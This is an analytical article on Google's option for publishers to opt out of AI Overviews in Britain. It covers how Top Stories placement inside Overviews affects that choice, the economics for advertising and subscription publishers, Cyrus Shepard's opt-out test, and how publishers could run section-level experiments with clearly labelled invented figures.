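Top Stories is the row of headlines and pictures that Google shows for searches about the news. It began as an ordinary search feature, and publishers value it because it puts their articles near the top of the page. In July, Shehata reported that Google was sometimes placing the whole row inside the AI Overview. This happened in 17.46% of British results and 15.5% of American ones for the trending news searches NewzDash tracked, counting only results that included Top Stories.

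| Type of news | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Sport | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| World | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| Business | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| National | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| Technology | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Health | 0% | 1.5% |

None of the results that NewzDash tracked showed headlines both inside the Overview and in a separate row below it.

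These percentages need some care because NewzDash sells tracking to publishers, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* noted that the company had not published the number of searches or the dates. If it tracked only 30 British health results, for example, it could plausibly have found none even if the true rate were as high as 10%. Shehata also wrote elsewhere that nearly one in six American trending news queries had the row inside an Overview. That overstates his finding, because the 15.5% excludes queries for which Google showed no Top Stories. Search Engine Journal reported that Kyle Sutton, head of SEO at The Washington Post, said everyone seemed to be seeing the new layout "a lot more often", which supports the trend but not the exact figures.

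Shehata expects a site that opts out to disappear from the row when the row is inside an Overview. He calls this a high-confidence interpretation of Google's description of the control, which says that an excluded site's links won't appear in the AI features. It is hard to see how else Google could apply that description. The effect on the rest of the page is less clear. Google might keep the row in the Overview with other newspapers' headlines, or move it back to its old position, where the excluded site could still appear.

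Suppose a British news site gets 100,000 visits a month from Top Stories, and its headlines get as many clicks inside an Overview as outside. Around 17,000 of those visits would come from inside Overviews. If the site opted out and Google kept the Top Stories row in the Overview without it, the site would lose all 17,000, but it might lose very few if Google moved the row back outside. An entertainment site could have nearly twice as many visits at risk, and a health site almost none.

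The first outcome seems more likely, since Google has no obvious reason to rearrange a results page for one missing newspaper. The newspaper might then complain to the CMA that Google had put an ordinary search feature under the AI control, so that opting out removed part of the newspaper's ordinary listing. The CMA would have to decide whether the row still counts as ordinary search when it appears inside an Overview.

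Google had not settled the question by 1 December, according to Wilson-Beales, and NewzDash does not appear to have published the test it promised. The new click figures may even make the matter harder to judge, because Google doesn't explain in its help pages whether clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an Overview count as AI clicks. If they do, some of the higher click-through rates may have little to do with the AI answer. Wilson-Beales suggests choosing ten stories with high rates, searching for their topics while they are live, and keeping screenshots of where the links appear.

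### Subscription and advertising publishers

Digiday thought that publishers with many subscribers might experiment with opting out, while those that depend on advertising had far less room to do so. An advertising site earns money from each visit, so a fall in search traffic reduces its income within days, whereas a newspaper's existing subscribers keep paying even if Google sends no visitors.

Suppose two publishers each earn £1 million a year, and opting out would cut their visits from Google by 10%. The first earns its money from advertising and gets 60% of its visits from Google, so it would lose about £60,000 a year. The second earns its money from subscriptions. A fifth of its income comes from people who subscribed that year, and half of them found it through Google, so it would lose about £10,000 in the first year. Its loss would grow in later years as the shortfall in subscribers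 accumulated.

The second publisher could also gain from opting out, because some subscribers will eventually cancel if AI answers give away what they pay for. With these invented numbers, opting out would pay for itself in the first year if it persuaded one subscriber in a hundred to stay. That is plausible for a specialist title whose findings appear nowhere else, but much less so for a general newspaper, because readers would get much the same summary from its competitors.

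A publisher that relies on advertising has no such compensation, and may already be struggling. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the introduction of AI Overviews. The timing doesn't prove that Overviews caused the whole fall, but a site that has lost that much traffic can't easily spend a month finding out whether a further loss would be 2% or 20%.

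Large publishers can also better withstand losing Google traffic. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, lost 800 million visits from Google between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, Digiday reported, and it is diversified enough to absorb the loss. Some big publishers had modelled leaving Google's index entirely. An executive told Digiday that this used to look suicidal but that "pretty much everyone's got a model for" it now. Modelling an exit is still far from deciding to leave, and these companies may be hoping that Google hears about their plans.

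### Who has opted out

There seems to be no public count of opt-outs, and no news publisher appears to have announced using the control or reported what happened to its traffic. In October, the head of one British publishing company said everyone was still holding off. The only published result comes from Cyrus Shepard, a search specialist who withdrew his own company's site for 28 days and reported the outcome on 5 November.

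Before Shepard opted the site out, it was getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its total in Google Search. They fell to zero within an hour, although Google tells owners to expect a few days, and came back almost as quickly when he opted in again. In the example he published, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results while it was missing from the AI answer. This is evidence that the control works and that opting out can be reversed.

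Google did not yet report AI clicks, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it was included in AI features with its total when it was excluded. He put the click-through rate in AI features at about 0.9% (range 0.7% to 1.1%), compared with 0.4% for the site in Search overall. At that rate, the 10% of impressions that came from AI features could account for about 21% of the clicks.

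These percentages imply that the site was getting only 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, including four to nine from AI features. Over 28 days, the loss would be roughly 125 to 250 clicks. That is more than one would expect from chance alone, but a change in demand for the site's subjects could explain some of it.

Shepard also reports that the ordinary links got about 2% more clicks when the site also appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. This would make R in the formula above negative. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) called the increase only "a possible lift", which seems right. On a site this small, 2% is between 11 and 22 clicks over the whole test, and chance would routinely move the total by 20 or 30.

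The site is also unusual. Its readers work in search marketing, and Shepard has deliberately optimised it to win citations in AI answers, so it probably had more to lose than most. He warns readers against applying his figures to their own sites. A newspaper would learn more about how much traffic is at risk from its own new click report than from his 21%.

Forrest fears that Google will use low take-up as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. He also worries that regulators in Brussels will copy the British arrangement before anyone knows whether it works. The first fear is reasonable, because the usage figures Google must send to the CMA won't show why a site didn't opt out, and January's poll didn't either.

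To find out why publishers stay in, the CMA could check whether opt-outs rose after 1 December, when publishers first saw their clicks. A clear rise would suggest that missing data had been holding them back. The CMA could also count the publishers that left and then returned, since they had tried the alternative, and ask a sample of those that stayed why they did. If take-up remained low among publishers that had good data and had run a test, Google could fairly argue that the AI answers were worth more to them than leaving. It cannot make that argument about the months before December, when publishers could not yet see their clicks.

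### How a publisher could test the control

A publisher doesn't have to risk its whole site. The control works by folder, so it could exclude one section, leave a similar one in, and compare how their traffic changes. Suppose a home magazine excludes its gardening section for four weeks and leaves its home improvement section in the AI answers. These results are invented:

| Section | Search clicks in the four weeks before | Search clicks in the four weeks of the test | Change |
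|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening (excluded) | 50,000 | 46,000 | −8% |
| Home improvement (included) | 40,000 | 38,800 | −3% |

If gardening had followed home improvement, its clicks would have fallen by 3% to 48,500. It got 46,000, so the magazine lost an estimated 2,500 clicks, or about 5%, by opting out. If Google's new report had shown 4,000 AI clicks for gardening in the four weeks before the opt-out, the magazine would have kept about 1,500 of them through its ordinary links. The magazine should count all clicks from Search, because AI clicks will fall to zero by design. If it can, it should also count subscriptions or sales, since the lost visitors may be worth more or less than the others.

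The comparison is reliable only if traffic to the two sections normally changes in similar ways. Gardening traffic falls in autumn as questions about boilers and draughts increase, so in a test that began in October, this seasonal shift would look like an effect of the control. The magazine can check for this by comparing the sections over earlier months, as if it had run the test then. If the gap between them often reached five points when both were in the AI answers, a five-point gap during the test would be very weak evidence of an effect. Small sections are especially likely to fail this check.

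The magazine also should not choose a section because of a recent bad month. Traffic often recovers after an unusually poor spell, and the magazine might credit the control with the recovery. It should leave its paywall, headlines and page layouts unchanged during the test. If an update to Google's ranking systems affects one section more than the other, the safest course is to start again.

The included section can also distort the result. If Google can no longer cite the magazine's gardening page on damp walls, it may cite the home improvement page instead. Home improvement would then gain clicks, so the comparison would overstate gardening's loss and give a misleading estimate for the whole site. Comparing two sections that rarely answer the same question would avoid this, but such sections are less likely to have similar traffic.

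Publishers can also easily make counting mistakes. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the chart counts two links from one site in the same AI answer as one impression. The table counts by page, and so does the chart once the owner filters it for particular addresses. A magazine that used the unfiltered chart before the test and a filtered one afterwards might mistake the difference in counting for a real change. The table also stops at 1,000 rows, too few for a large archive.

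Reversing the two sections after four weeks would make the test much more convincing. If gardening recovered when it returned to the AI answers and home improvement fell when it left, coincidence would be unlikely to explain both changes. Four weeks may still be too short to detect harm to a magazine's reputation, because people who stop seeing its name may stop looking for it only gradually. The result would also apply only while its competitors stayed in the AI answers.

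The page-level control due by March 2027 should allow a better experiment. A publisher could take 1,000 articles and exclude a random half. Season, news and ranking updates would then affect both halves about equally, so the publisher would not need to find two sections whose traffic happens to rise and fall together. It would still have to keep articles on the same subject in the same half, so that Google couldn't replace an excluded article with a similar one from the other half.
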